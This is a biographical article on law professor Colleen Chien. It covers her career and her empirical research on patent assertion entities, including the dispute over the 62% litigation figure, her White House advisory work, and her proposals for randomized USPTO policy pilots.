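# Colleen V. Chien: career in patent scholarship, government and law teaching

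## From engineering and patent practice to the Santa Clara law faculty

Colleen V. Chien is a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, known for her empirical research on the US patent system, especially on companies that use patents mainly to collect license fees. She coined the term "patent assertion entity" for such companies in 2010, and federal agencies soon adopted it. She also advised the Obama White House on intellectual property, and her later research also covers criminal records and artificial intelligence.

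### Engineering, journalism and consulting

Chien left Stanford in 1996 with two degrees, one in engineering and one in science, technology and society. Santa Clara University's press release *Santa Clara Law Prof. Colleen Chien Joins White House Office of Science* (2013) lists both. A student newspaper article from the following month, *Former Law Professor Hired at Capitol* (Olson, 2013), gives the year of the Stanford degrees as 2002, which is when Chien finished law school. Olson seems to have confused the two dates.

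Chien worked as a spacecraft engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the California center that builds and operates many of the agency's robotic probes, but the year is uncertain. Her member biography at the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and professors that drafts model laws, mentions the job without a date, as does Santa Clara University's *Colleen Chien Awarded Young Scholar Medal* (2017). Both list it between consulting and journalism, in no evident order. Because it was an engineering job, she may have held it around the time of her engineering degree, but that is a guess.

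In 1997 Chien held a Fulbright grant, from the US government's international exchange program, at the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ). Nine Filipino journalists founded this nonprofit in 1989 because they saw a need for reporting that went beyond the day's news, according to PCIJ's *Who We Are*. PCIJ's catalog of investigations lists four reports under Chien's name, all from 1997 and all about electricity. Two concern access to it; according to the headline of the first, energy policy had left 17 million Filipinos in the dark. The other two concern pollution from power plants. According to one, coal rather than haze from Indonesia was to blame for the trouble in Calaca, a Philippine town with a coal-fired plant. According to the other, the government was moving slowly on power plant pollution because it feared brownouts.

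Chien then worked at Dean and Company, a strategy consulting firm, until 1999. Santa Clara Law's faculty profile, *Colleen Chien*, describes the work as advising technology startups. Chien attended Berkeley's law school, then called Boalt Hall, from 1999 to 2002 and founded Boalt.org, a student group for public interest work on technology.

### Patent practice at Fenwick & West

After law school, Chien joined the San Francisco office of Fenwick & West, a Silicon Valley law firm. She was first an associate and then special counsel, a title firms commonly give to experienced lawyers who are not partners. Her work was mostly patent prosecution, which means applying for patents on behalf of inventors and companies and arguing for those applications before the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

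A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. It does not give the owner a right to make the invention, so someone who patents a better bicycle lamp may still need permission from whoever holds the patent on its battery. In return for the right to exclude, the owner must publish a description good enough for a skilled person to build the invention.

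Most of the work of getting a patent goes into its claims, the numbered sentences at the end of the document that define what the owner controls. Suppose an inventor has made a bicycle lamp that brightens when the rider brakes. The patent prosecutor describes how the lamp works and then drafts claims, usually starting with a broad one, such as a claim to any vehicle lamp whose brightness changes with speed. An examiner at the USPTO searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether the claimed invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field. If an old patent on a car lamp already describes the idea, the examiner rejects the claim. The prosecutor can argue that the examiner has misread the old patent, or can narrow the claim, say to a bicycle lamp that draws its power from the brake. Several rounds of this are common, and the process often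 takes two years or more. If the examiner allows the claims and the applicant pays the fee, the USPTO issues the patent.

Representing patent applicants calls for technical as well as legal knowledge. The USPTO's registration exam for this work is open only to people with scientific or technical training, and an engineering degree ordinarily qualifies.

Patent owners have to find infringers themselves, because no public agency does it for them. They can then negotiate a license, which is permission to use the invention for a fee, or sue in federal court. A court that finds infringement can award money and order the infringer to stop, though since a 2006 Supreme Court decision courts no longer grant such orders almost automatically. The accused company can argue that its product falls outside the patent's claims. It can also argue that the USPTO should never have granted the patent, since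 a court may cancel a claim that an examiner allowed. Taking a case through trial can cost each side millions of dollars, so most cases settle.

These costs explain why companies that make products hold large numbers of patents they never intend to sue on. A modern phone contains thousands of patentable parts and methods, and two rival phone makers can hardly avoid using some of each other's. If one sues, the other searches its own portfolio and sues back, putting both companies' sales at risk. So they tend to leave each other alone or sign a cross-license, a contract that lets each use the other's patents. Because patents deter lawsuits in this way, a company with few of them has reason to buy or file for more. But the threat of a countersuit doesn't deter a patent owner that sells no products, because it has no sales to lose. Such owners became the subject of Chien's best-known research.

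Chien was already doing research while in practice. In 2003, a year after law school, she published an empirical article on compulsory licensing, in which a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent. Drug companies had long argued that the practice would sharply reduce research, because they fund research in the hope of obtaining patents. Chien took six compulsory licenses on drug patents from the 1980s and 1990s and compared the affected companies' patenting and other measures of inventive activity before and after. She found no uniform decline and very little sign of harm. She reasonably called the findings anecdotal, since six cases can cast doubt on the claim that compulsory licensing always hurts innovation but are too few to show how often it does, or under what conditions. She concluded only that developing countries that needed cheaper AIDS drugs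 should consider the option more closely.

Published accounts disagree on how long Chien worked at Fenwick. One gives the dates as 2002 to 2012, which would overlap with her first five years as a professor. Biographies from the American Law Institute and Santa Clara University place the whole job before she moved to teaching in 2007. The earlier end date is better supported because it comes from Chien's employer and a professional body to which she belongs. A part-time role at the firm after 2007 would reconcile the accounts, but neither biography mentions one. Chien also held a fellowship at Stanford's Center for Law and the Biosciences in 2006.

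### Santa Clara and the High Tech Law Institute

Chien joined the law faculty at Santa Clara University in 2007. The law school had built much of its identity on its location in Silicon Valley, centering this effort on the High Tech Law Institute, since renamed the Datta Center for High Tech Law. Before Chien arrived, the school had announced that it offered more than 50 courses in intellectual property and technology law, a master's program for practicing lawyers and a specialist journal. As a new professor of patent law, she therefore had colleagues in related fields and students who had often come for the subject.

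The institute also brought in patent officials. According to Santa Clara Law, its events included two conferences with Duke University's law school in 2016 on patent quality, meaning roughly how often the USPTO grants patents it should not. The conferences were tied to a USPTO program to improve its examination of patent applications. In 2017 the institute hosted the European Patent Office to compare European and American rules on what can be patented.

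Chien told the *Silicon Valley Business Journal*, in a remark quoted by Olson, that for "technology policy geeks like me" a professorship in intellectual property was "sort of the perfect job". She was an associate professor by September 2013, when she took leave for the White House post, and still one in March 2017. Sometime in the following year the law faculty recommended her for full professor. Santa Clara Law announced the recommendation, noting that the university had not yet approved it. By April 2018 the school was calling her a professor.

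Eric Goldman, who works mainly on Internet law and came to Santa Clara in 2006, saw most of this firsthand. *Application for Promotion and Tenure* (Goldman, 2007) lists him as academic director of the High Tech Law Institute in the fall of 2007. Goldman has written that he was not on the appointments committee when Santa Clara hired Chien. He later chaired the committees that considered her for tenure and for promotion, and wrote the part of each report on her scholarship.

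Eric Goldman's *A Tribute to My Departing Colleague, Prof. Colleen Chien* looks back on the 15 years they worked together before she left. He recalled that their work overlapped little at first because "Entry-level Colleen was all about patents". He moved toward her field first, supporting the institute's patent work as a director. About a decade before the tribute, he and Chien organized two patent conferences and wrote a short piece on patents together. Chien later moved toward his field when her interest in artificial intelligence led her to questions that Internet lawyers usually handle, and her government work took her further in that direction.

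Goldman's tribute is not neutral. He calls himself one of Chien's "chief evangelists", nominated her for several awards, and used the same post to advertise two openings on the faculty. But he knew her scholarship better than most. He estimated that he had read more of her papers than almost anyone outside her family, through her tenure and promotion reviews and the drafts they exchanged.

Other records support his point about artificial intelligence. In April 2018 the institute's student journal put Chien on the program of a daylong event about AI tools for lawyers. That October, Columbia Law School's *Visiting Professors Offer Fresh Viewpoints* announced that Chien would introduce a course on the technology, business, law and policy of AI in the school's short January term and teach patents in the spring. So by early 2019 she was teaching both patents and AI, several years before ChatGPT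 made AI a standard topic in law schools.

Goldman's account is incomplete because it follows only the path that led toward his own field. It leaves out criminal justice, which the opening lines of Chien's Santa Clara Law faculty profile list with patents and intellectual property as a subject of her empirical research. The phrase "all about patents" is also a little too narrow for her early work. The 2003 article was about patents, but the question behind it was whether poor countries could get AIDS drugs.

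In 2019, Chien held two visiting posts, one at Columbia as Justin D'Atri Visiting Professor of Law and the other at the University of Chicago Law School. She had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley's Center for Law and Technology in 2015, after her White House post, and a fellow in 2018 of the Stanford Computational Policy Lab, a research group that applied data analysis to public policy.

Chien remained at Santa Clara until 2023. In her farewell post, *5 Ways to Promote Scholarship and Junior Scholars in Law Schools*, she credited the school with giving her a place to grow and Goldman with being a partner in helping younger scholars develop. She added that visits to other law schools had given her ideas for doing this. She then moved to Berkeley, where she had studied law.

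## Research on patent trolls and the dispute over its numbers

Two years after joining the Santa Clara faculty, Chien published a count of who was filing high-technology patent lawsuits. Technology companies were then blaming much of the patent system's trouble on "patent trolls", a loose insult for patent owners that sue without making anything. Many scholars preferred "non-practicing entity" (NPE), meaning a patent owner that does not make products using its patents. An NPE can be a university or a lone inventor as well as a company that buys patents in order to sue.

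For *Of Trolls, Davids, Goliaths, and Kings* (2009), Chien studied federal suits over hardware, software and financial patents from January 2000 to March 2008. There were about 2,300, according to the 2010 *Literature Review* by CCIA, a technology trade association. Non-practicing entities (NPEs) filed 17% of them. In *Analyzing the Role of Non-Practicing Entities in the Patent System*, Schwartz and Kesan (2013) reported Chien's result as showing that practicing companies, those with products, filed over 80%. The true share may be slightly lower, because Chien listed suits by individual inventors separately, at 4%. The largest group, 28% of the suits, was between large companies. Large companies had built up patents partly to deter each other from suing, and Chien concluded that for many of them this was at best an incomplete strategy.

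The NPE share was 28% rather than 17% when Chien counted defendants instead of suits and included cases in which accused companies sued first, asking a court to declare that they did not infringe. NPEs often named several defendants in one suit. Measured by suits, the NPE share doubled from 10% in 2000–2001 to 20% from 2006 to March 2008.

### How defensive patents reach the market

In *From Arms Race to Marketplace* (2010), Chien explained where the patents in many of these suits came from, starting with the stockpiles that technology companies had built for defense. She traced this stockpiling to a few early campaigns to collect royalties. In the mid-1980s Texas Instruments, close to bankruptcy, began suing and demanding royalties, and by one estimate it collected $4 billion over the next decade and a half. IBM followed in the 1990s. Companies that grew tired of paying built portfolios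 of their own. Cisco, which makes network equipment, filed for one patent in its first ten years and for more than 750 a year by 2002. The size of a portfolio mattered more than its quality, because nobody could afford to study thousands of patents one by one. A patent broker told a government hearing that in some negotiations the two sides' stacks of patents were measured with a ruler.

Many of these patents were unused, and a patent can outlast the product, strategy or even company behind it. A bankrupt startup may sell its remaining patents, as may a healthy company that has closed a business line and no longer wants to pay the fees that keep them in force. Chien studied the catalogs of Ocean Tomo, which held public patent auctions, and found that public companies had offered almost a quarter of the 511 lots from fall 2006 to spring 2009. Sun Microsystems, IBM and AT&T offered the most.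 She also cited another analyst's finding that companies with products had supplied about half the lots but bought only about 11% of those that sold. Intellectual Ventures, a patent holding company, bought most of the rest.

Public auctions were a small part of the patent trade, and Chien noted that product companies may have preferred to buy in private. Nobody had measured the whole market, so she could show that some patents moved from corporate stockpiles to people who sued to enforce them, but not how many.

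Technology companies worried most about the patent buyers Chien called patent assertion entities (PAEs), which she defined as entities that use patents mainly to obtain license fees rather than to support the development or transfer of technology. This definition separates PAEs from other non-practicing entities (NPEs), such as research organizations and funds that buy patents defensively.

A large patent portfolio is little defense against a patent assertion entity (PAE), because a PAE has no products to countersue over. It risks little beyond its legal fees and has no core business for a lawsuit to disrupt. It also doesn't need many patents. One PAE, NTP, asserted five against Research In Motion, the maker of the BlackBerry, and received a $612 million settlement.

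A company with products can get much the same immunity by suing outside its own field. General Electric's licensing arm, for example, sued over modem technology, which was outside the company's core business. A plaintiff is protected when it has no business in the defendant's field that a countersuit could target, and PAEs are the clearest example.

This led Chien to distinguish a patent's intrinsic value from what she called its "exclusion value", the amount an owner is likely to extract by asserting it against others. People who value patents usually look at intrinsic qualities, such as how broad the claims are, but exclusion value also depends on who owns the patent. Suppose a rival would pay a phone maker $5 million to settle a suit over one patent, but would first countersue and cost the phone maker $20 million. The phone maker will never sue, so the patent's exclusion value in its hands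 is close to zero. A PAE faces no countersuit and can pursue the full $5 million. If the phone maker sells it the patent for $1 million, both come out ahead.

Companies that stockpiled patents for safety could therefore end up supplying the patents used in later lawsuits. Chien's remedies relied more on patent owners than on Congress. She wanted companies to file fewer and better patents, to donate or abandon unused ones instead of selling them, and to defend themselves jointly when a PAE sued many of them at once. A reviewer on the blog Written Description praised how she traced individual patents from owner to owner, but thought the reforms needed more detail. That criticism seems right, because a struggling company has little reason to give away a patent that a PAE will buy. This may be why Chien also suggested a tax break for donations.

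### Small companies as targets

Large companies led the public argument about trolls, but Chien studied small ones in *Startups and Patent Trolls* (2012). She used a database of patent suits since 2006, nearly 20 interviews and a survey of 223 technology startups. In the litigation data, at least 55% of the unique defendants in suits brought by patent assertion entities (PAEs) had annual revenue of $10 million or less, compared with 16% of those in suits brought by operating companies.

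Chien counted unique companies, so a phone maker that PAEs sued forty times counts the same as a startup that one PAE sued once. Most of the companies that PAEs sued were small, but this does not show that small companies faced most of the suits or paid most of the money. RPX (2013), a firm that sells protection against such suits, reported that large companies still seemed to bear most of the cost. This is consistent with Chien's claim that small companies paid more relative to their size.

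Of the 223 startups in the survey, 79 had received a patent demand. Of those, 35% said they had mainly responded by fighting, 22% by doing nothing and 18% by settling. The seven companies that fought in court and gave figures spent $857,000 on average. The average was $340,000 for the 12 that settled and $168,000 for the 18 that fought outside court. These samples are so small that a single $3 million case would account for half of the average for the seven that fought in court. Many startups also reported delaying hiring, changing a product or closing a business line, and the smallest companies were the most likely to report these effects. Chien did not draw the sample at random, and startups with a bad experience had more reason to answer, so the results are weak evidence of how common demands were.

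She followed this with a larger survey for the New America Foundation, a think tank. *Patent Assertion and Startup Innovation* (2013) drew on responses from about 300 venture capitalists and venture-backed startups. Among those with patent experience, 75% of the investors and 20% of the startups had been affected by an NPE demand. Investors would be expected to report more because each oversees many companies. Santa Clara University's press release, *Report Examines the Impact of "Patent Assertions" on Startups and VCs* (2013), gives both 90% and 20% for the startups. The 90% appears to be a mistake, since Chien's own summary gives nearly 90% for technology investors.

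Chien also recorded the benefits that startups reported from selling patents to NPEs, which an estimated 5% had done. Schwartz and Kesan argue that a small patent owner often cannot afford to sue, and that a buyer who takes on the risk pays for an invention that might otherwise earn nothing. Critics answer that the buyers and their lawyers keep most of the money. Chien's 2012 research gave the critics some support. She found that startups often sold when they were in distress, and that investors and creditors then shared the proceeds.

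Most of the investors in the 2013 survey thought NPEs were bad for innovation, including the few whose companies had sold patents to them. Still, 71% of the investors called patents vital to innovation in their industry. Chien warned against generalizing any of these results to all startups and investors.

### The 62% figure

In December 2012 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held a workshop on patent assertion entities (PAEs). Chien gave the first presentation, according to the transcript of the FTC's *Patent Assertion Entities Activities Workshop*. She reported that PAEs had filed 61% of patent suits so far that year, up from 45% in 2011 and 29% in 2010. The full-year figure, 62%, spread quickly. RPX's *Tracking PAE Activity* (2013) gives the count behind it, 2,921 of 4,701 suits.

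The law changed during the period compared. In 2010, some courts let a patent owner sue many unrelated companies in one lawsuit. The America Invents Act, a patent reform enacted in September 2011, tightened the rules on joinder, which govern when one suit may name several defendants. After that, patent owners generally had to sue unrelated companies separately.

Suppose, for example, that PAEs file 10 suits against 10 defendants each, and everyone else files 90 suits against one defendant each. PAEs have filed 10% of the suits. The next year, the law allows only one defendant per suit, and everyone accuses as many companies as before. PAEs now file 100 of 190 suits, or 53%. Their share of suits has grown fivefold, but their share of defendants is 53% in both years.

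In *Unpacking Patent Assertion Entities (PAEs)* (2014), law professors Cotropia, Kesan and Schwartz checked how far this explained the actual figures. They classified the suits themselves, placing each patent owner in one of eight groups, and published the data. After removing duplicates and suits of other kinds, they had 2,520 suits from 2010 and 5,185 from 2012. They left out 2011 because patent owners had hurried to file suits before the new rules took effect.

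The number of suits had doubled, but the number of different patent owners behind them had risen only from 1,588 to 1,667, and the number of defendants had fallen slightly, from 9,894 to 9,419. This pattern was clearest among patent holding companies, which exist only to own and enforce patents. Their suits rose from 400 to 1,946, while the defendants in those suits rose only from 2,907 to 3,097, so the average fell from about seven defendants per suit to fewer than two. Cotropia and colleagues attributed most of the rise in suits to joinder and called the reported explosion in PAE litigation "almost completely a myth".

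| PAE share | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Suits, as Chien reported from RPX data | 29% | 62% |
| Defendants, according to RPX | 55% | 59% |
| Defendants, broad definition, according to Cotropia and colleagues | 53.3% | 54.9% |
| Defendants, patent buyers only, according to Cotropia and colleagues | 34.1% | 39.5% |

Under the broad definition, which includes universities and individual inventors, PAEs accounted for a majority of accused infringers in both years. Counting only companies that had bought their patents from others, the increase was modest. That figure may understate the change, because PAEs kept suing about as many companies after 2011, when each additional defendant usually meant another filing fee. Cotropia and colleagues also suspected a large, real increase between 2003 and 2010, though they had not studied it. Chien's 2009 figures also suggest an increase for high-tech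 patents.

Chien herself said in December 2012 that the new joinder rules probably explained both the rise in suits and a drop in defendants, according to The Register's *Trolls and their ilk now file majority of patent suits* (2012). She added that nobody knew whether PAEs were making more claims overall, since they send many demands for every suit they file. The following month, RPX also linked the rise to joinder. In March 2013, just before a congressional hearing, Chien published *Patent Trolls by the Numbers* on the blog Patently-O. In the abstract, she gives the 62% without mentioning joinder, though she also gives the PAE share of defendants, 59%, and acknowledges relying heavily on proprietary research. The 62% was accurate as a share of suits under RPX's definition, but it misled people who compared it with the 29% and took the difference for a change in behavior.

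RPX also kept its data secret, so outsiders could not check which companies it had counted as PAEs, and it made its money from companies that feared PAE suits. Its count included every suit by an individual inventor, though many people would not call an inventor enforcing a patent a PAE. Cotropia and colleagues wanted policymakers to heavily discount such data. Their own data also required judgment, but because it was open, readers could see where they had used it. For example, they classed Uniloc, which others call a troll, as an operating company because its website had offered products, and they admitted that this was a close call.

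### The term and the proposals in Washington

*The direct costs from NPE disputes* (Bessen and Meurer, 2014) credits Chien with coining "patent assertion entity". The FTC had used a similar term, "patent assertion firms", in 2003, in a passage that *Trolls or Market-Makers?* (Shrestha, 2010) quotes. Chien added a settled name with a definition. Within months, in March 2011, the FTC used the name for firms that focus primarily on purchasing and asserting patents, a definition that Leavitt's *Patent Assertion Entities* reproduces. The FTC's definition is narrower than Chien's in one respect, because it leaves out owners that assert only patents they obtained themselves.

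Congress used the term that September in the America Invents Act, which ordered the Government Accountability Office to study the effects of litigation by non-practicing entities and patent assertion entities. The office's report came out in August 2013 but covered only suits from 2007 to 2011, too early to show much of the joinder effect.

The term is still in use. Hosokawa (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, uses "troll" for a PAE that relies more on procedural leverage than on the merits of its technology. Under this definition, a PAE is not necessarily a troll, a distinction Chien had also drawn in 2012.

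In June 2013 the White House published a report on PAEs that used Chien's term, cited her research and repeated the rise from 29% to 62%. In comments to the University of Illinois news bureau, Kesan objected that the president's advisers had looked only at the raw number of suits. Chien joined the White House staff later that year.

That same week Chien published an opinion article in the *New York Times*, "Make Patent Trolls Pay in Court", with Randall Rader and David Hricik. Rader was chief judge of the Federal Circuit, the court that hears nearly all patent appeals, and Hricik was a law professor. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so a PAE can ask for a settlement just below the cost of a defense, which gives even an innocent company a reason to pay. The three urged judges to make more use of their existing power to order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees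 in exceptional patent cases. By their count, judges had done so in only 20 of nearly 3,000 cases filed in 2011.

Chien had made a similar case in April, in testimony to a House subcommittee that became the basis of a law review article (2013). The White House also asked Congress in June to give judges more discretion over fees. In 2014 the Supreme Court's decision in *Octane Fitness v. ICON* made fee awards easier to obtain. The justices relied on the ordinary meaning of "exceptional" in the statute, and the order of events does not show that the article influenced them. Many technology companies had also been asking for such changes. There is much stronger evidence that officials used Chien's term and figures than that she changed the law.

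In 2017 the American Law Institute gave Chien its Young Scholars Medal, which honors early-career law professors whose work is relevant to public policy and could improve the law. The award shows that leading judges, lawyers and scholars thought highly of her research, but it isn't evidence that she caused any particular reform.

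## Advising the White House, the Commerce Department and the patent office

After supplying Washington with figures on patent assertion entities (PAEs) for several years, Chien joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) on September 16, 2013. She became senior advisor for intellectual property and innovation to Todd Park, the US chief technology officer. According to Santa Clara University, the post also covered privacy, open government and civil liberties.

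The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates related policy across the executive branch. Several bodies share responsibility for patent policy. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), part of the Commerce Department, examines applications, and the International Trade Commission can block infringing imports. Only Congress can change the patent statute, and courts interpret it. An OSTP adviser can bring officials together, draft proposals and argue for them, but cannot issue a regulation, spend another department's money or tell the USPTO to reject an application. Because other people made the decisions on nearly everything Chien worked on, it is hard to say how much credit is hers.

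Two weeks after Chien started, Congress failed to agree on funding and much of the government shut down until mid-October. Olson reported that work at OSTP had practically stopped. Chien stayed until 2015, serving under Park and then his successor, Megan Smith.

### The patent agenda of June 2013

The administration had set its patent agenda three months before Chien arrived, with seven proposals to Congress and five executive actions that agencies could take themselves. For example, the USPTO was to train examiners to look harder at vaguely worded software claims. It was also to make patent owners disclose who really controlled a patent, since some PAEs sued through shell companies.

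In February 2014, the White House's *Protecting American Inventors and Innovators* reported "major progress" and announced further actions, including helping examiners find earlier technology and providing free legal help to inventors who could not afford a lawyer.

The USPTO published a draft of the ownership rule in January 2014, but patent owners objected and the agency never adopted it. Chien (2019) may have been referring to this episode in her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Promoting the Progress and Ensuring Patent Quality Through Rigorous Policy Evaluation*. She noted that because the USPTO has no power to make substantive patent rules, even asking applicants to name the ultimate owner brings accusations that it is overstepping.

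In December 2013 the House voted 325 to 91 to pass the Innovation Act, which contained several of the administration's proposals. The Senate dropped its own version in May 2014, and no such bill became law before Chien left the White House.

### Other White House projects

Chien co-wrote several White House blog posts in 2014 about work outside patent litigation. The posts promoted the administration's projects, so they are better evidence of its aims than of its results.

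The largest sums were in education. The White House's *Expanding Opportunity through Open Educational Resources*, by Chien and Hal Plotkin of the Education Department, promoted course materials that anyone may use and adapt for free. Its main example was a $2 billion Labor Department program that required community colleges to openly license anything new they made with the money. A year later the White House's *Open Education Week 2015* (2015) counted more than 1,500 new programs of study at over 700 colleges. The grants began before Chien's term, however, and the count does not show how often other colleges reused the materials, which was the purpose of the license. In September 2014 the administration added open education to its national plan for open government. SPARC welcomed this in *White House Announces Open Education Initiative in Open Government Plan* (2014) but called the goals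 "relatively small in scale".

A second education project concerned how the government pays for learning software. A "pull mechanism", such as a prize or a promise to buy, pays only for results, unlike a research grant, which pays for work whether or not it produces anything useful. Five countries and a foundation had used one to promise $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease. *Paying for Success to Transform Learning*, a White House post by Chien and OSTP's Tom Kalil, reported that the office had asked the public how to apply this to education and received more than 40 substantive responses. The office also took part in a meeting on the subject in Silicon Valley that June. A vaccine buyer can specify in advance what the vaccine must do, but respondents proposed measures of success in education as different as employability and civic engagement. The post announced no federal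 prize or purchase.

The open data project led the administration to propose clarifications to its open data policy. Works by federal employees are free of copyright in the United States, but agencies also publish data from outside contributors, and users may not know whether they can reuse it. On May 19, 2014, OSTP and American University brought lawyers, officials and programmers together to discuss licenses. Afterward the administration proposed the clarifications through a "pull request", the method programmers use to suggest changes to shared code. According to the White House (2014), this was the first time it had done so with a government policy document.

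In *Accelerating Green Technology Transfer to Impact American Lives*, Chien and Zielinski (2014) wrote about moving environmental inventions from federal laboratories into use. Their examples included a charger that could add 60 to 80 miles to an electric car's range in 15 minutes, and a Navy process for turning seawater into fuel, which had powered a model aircraft. These were the laboratories' own achievements, and the examples do not show that the administration had sped up the transfer of such inventions to companies.

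Chien also worked on the US-China Innovation Dialogue, held in Beijing on July 8, 2014. TMCnet's *Outcomes of the Fifth US-China Innovation Dialogue* (2014) reprints the summary she wrote with two OSTP colleagues. China agreed to design a pilot project to address concerns about its tax break for high-technology companies, which required applicants to hold a global exclusive license. To qualify, a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary might need worldwide rights to the parent's technology. Both countries also promised to respect contracts between employers and inventors on payment for inventions, which the specialist blog China IPR highlighted in *Innovation Policy* (2014). They made this promise "in line with their domestic laws", so China remained free to regulate such payments.

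### The case for policy pilots

Back at Santa Clara, Chien turned to how agencies could find out whether their policies work. *Rigorous Policy Pilots* (Chien 2019), published in the *Iowa Law Review*, defines a rigorous pilot as a temporary change in law or policy, made in order to learn from it with well-designed methods. She thought agencies avoided such pilots because they seemed unfair, possibly illegal, difficult and rare. She argued that they were presumptively legal, feasible and increasingly common.

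The USPTO had already run such a program for trademarks, picking 500 registrations at random and requiring their owners to submit extra proof that they were using the marks. Chien (2019) explained on Patently-O that random selection made the findings representative and spread the burden fairly. The USPTO later expanded the program and made it permanent.

Most of the USPTO's patent pilots had no random comparison group. If applicants who choose a faster procedure get their patents sooner, the procedure may have helped, or people with simple inventions may have been more likely to sign up. If the agency instead picks at random which willing applicants get the procedure, the two groups should be alike in everything else.

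In a companion essay, *Rigorous Policy Pilots the USPTO Could Try*, Chien (2019) proposed several trials, including one to help small inventors. Small companies, nonprofits and individuals pay reduced patent fees. They filed 33% of the applications made in 2000 but received only 25% of the resulting patents. Chien suspected that drafting errors were one cause. For example, a claim may refer to "said aluminum box" after mentioning only "a box", leaving it unclear whether they are the same box. Examiners raised clarity problems of this kind in 26% of their official letters to large applicants, 36% to small ones and 43% to the smallest, called micro entities.

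Commercial software can catch many such errors, and Chien suggested that the USPTO offer it free to a random sample of applicants. Suppose 2,000 small applicants are preparing to file. The USPTO offers the software to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and 600 use it. Examiners then handle all 2,000 applications as usual. If 30% of the applicants offered the software receive a clarity rejection, compared with 36% of the others, and the gap is larger than chance would likely produce, the offer has cut the rejection rate by six percentage points.

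The 30% has to include the 400 people who ignored the offer. Careful applicants are more likely to try the software, so counting only the 600 users would bring back the bias that the lottery removed. If the offer made no difference to those who ignored it, the whole six-point drop came from the 60% who used the software, and the effect on them was ten points.

Fewer drafting errors would not necessarily lead to more patents, because a well-written application can still describe an old idea. Chien therefore also wanted the USPTO to track how many patents it issued and whether the gap between small and large applicants closed.

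She also proposed a test for gender bias among patent examiners. According to a study by Kyle Jensen and colleagues that she cites, all-women teams were 21% less likely than all-male teams to get a patent, or 7% less likely after accounting for the field of technology. The gap was wider for inventors with familiar names, such as Jane, than for those with unfamiliar names, which suggests that examiners may respond to names. But men and women were about equally likely to have an application approved at the first review, before the applicant's persistence could matter. To separate the effects of bias and persistence, the USPTO could send examiners identical applications under male and female names and ask them to rate each one. Chien calculated that this would take about 93 ratings per group to detect an effect of 20%, and 771 to detect one of 7%. Examiners may rate a test file differently from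 a real application, however, so finding no difference would not fully rule out bias.

A third proposal dealt with the rule that abstract ideas and laws of nature are not patentable, which had caused years of dispute over software and medical tests. Chien proposed a trial that would let applicants postpone this question until they had settled everything else. The rule was the only remaining ground for rejection in 2% of the examiner letters that came before an applicant gave up, so many cases might never reach the question. In 2022, at the request of two senators, the USPTO tried a related idea, letting some applicants delay their answers to such rejections. Examiners chose whether to take part, so the pilot lacked the random comparison Chien had recommended.

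### The 2019 Senate testimony

On October 30, 2019, Chien presented these ideas at a Senate subcommittee hearing on how to prevent poor-quality patents. She urged senators to look at the search for prior art, the earlier technology that can show an invention is not new, although much of the debate in Washington was about abstract ideas. By her figures, abstract ideas and related issues came up in 11% to 15% of examiners' letters, while over 90% of patents had faced a rejection based on prior art.

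Chien argued that American examiners relied too heavily on earlier patents and missed scientific articles and other publications. Her companion essay examined 240 patents that the USPTO's appeal board had later found invalid and that Europe's patent office had also examined. American examiners had cited non-patent publications in 14% of cases, European examiners in 34%, the appeal board in 45% and the applicants in 72%. The comparison with the board is somewhat unfair to examiners, because challengers bring the board their best evidence and explain why it matters. The comparison with Europe is fairer because both offices examined the same inventions, but patents that end up before the board are not typical.

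IPWatchdog (2019) reported that Melissa Wasserman, another law professor at the hearing, thought examiners needed more time. Chien found the research behind this persuasive, but thought teamwork and the timing of searches mattered too. In written answers to senators in *How can Congress Prevent the Issuance of Poor Quality Patents?*, Chien (2019) estimated that a full examination took 30 to 32 hours in Europe and about 21 in the United States. European examiners also work in teams of three, while senior American examiners mostly work alone. Chien proposed a pilot in which examiners could get extra hours or a colleague's help with difficult cases.

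Another pilot would copy the European practice of searching first. The examiner would make one thorough search at the start, and applicants who saw that their chances were poor could withdraw early. Chien suggested that the initial search should bind the examiner. That would give applicants certainty, but the USPTO might then have to ignore a decisive document that turned up later.

She also suggested lower renewal fees for owners who declared that they held a patent only for defense. The proposal concerned the corporate patent stockpiles she had studied earlier. If the declaration also bound later buyers, a PAE could not buy such a patent and sue over it.

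Chien did not claim that American patents were worse overall. She pointed out that the USPTO's appeal board canceled 26% of the claims challenged in its main review procedure, while European opposition proceedings led to the cancellation or amendment of 63%. She thought many proposals of the day were still too uncertain to adopt across the whole system, so they should be tested first.

### Objections to randomized pilots

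The main legal objection is that a lottery treats similar people differently. Chien reviewed the cases and concluded that courts would probably accept this when the purpose was to learn something useful. The legal risk is lower still when applicants volunteer or when the pilot changes only how examiners work. It is higher when a pilot puts new duties on applicants, because the USPTO has limited power to make rules.

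Chien expected the practical problems to be harder, especially in expanding a successful pilot. Spending more time on each application would lengthen the backlog, and the USPTO would have to negotiate changes in working conditions with the examiners' union. The office also depends on fees, some of which it collects only after granting a patent, so a reform that led to fewer grants could reduce its revenue.

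There is also no agreed measure of patent quality. Courts review only a small and unusual share of patents, often years after the grant. Chien recommended combining several imperfect measures, such as European decisions on the same invention and fresh reviews by outside experts. This is sensible, but it would let an agency see the results and afterward pick whichever measure looked best. *How Federal Agencies Have Used Rigorous Policy Pilots to Learn* (Chien, 2019) included a partial remedy, registering experiments publicly in advance.

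Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a patent scholar at Stanford, also wanted more randomized experiments, but argued in *Patent Experimentalism* (2015) that fixed trials suit some questions poorly, such as the patentability of new technologies. She preferred to let examiners and judges try different approaches and defend them to their peers. Chien's trial on abstract ideas partly avoids this problem because it tests when examiners should raise the question rather than how they should answer it.

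There is good evidence that randomized research on patent examination is feasible. In *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, Ho and Ouellette describe a three-year field experiment in which 336 scientific experts commented on pending applications. The researchers sent the comments to the USPTO, and examiners searched more as a result. But the researchers ran the trial from outside the USPTO, so the agency did not have to change its procedures.

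### The Biden transition, Commerce and the USPTO

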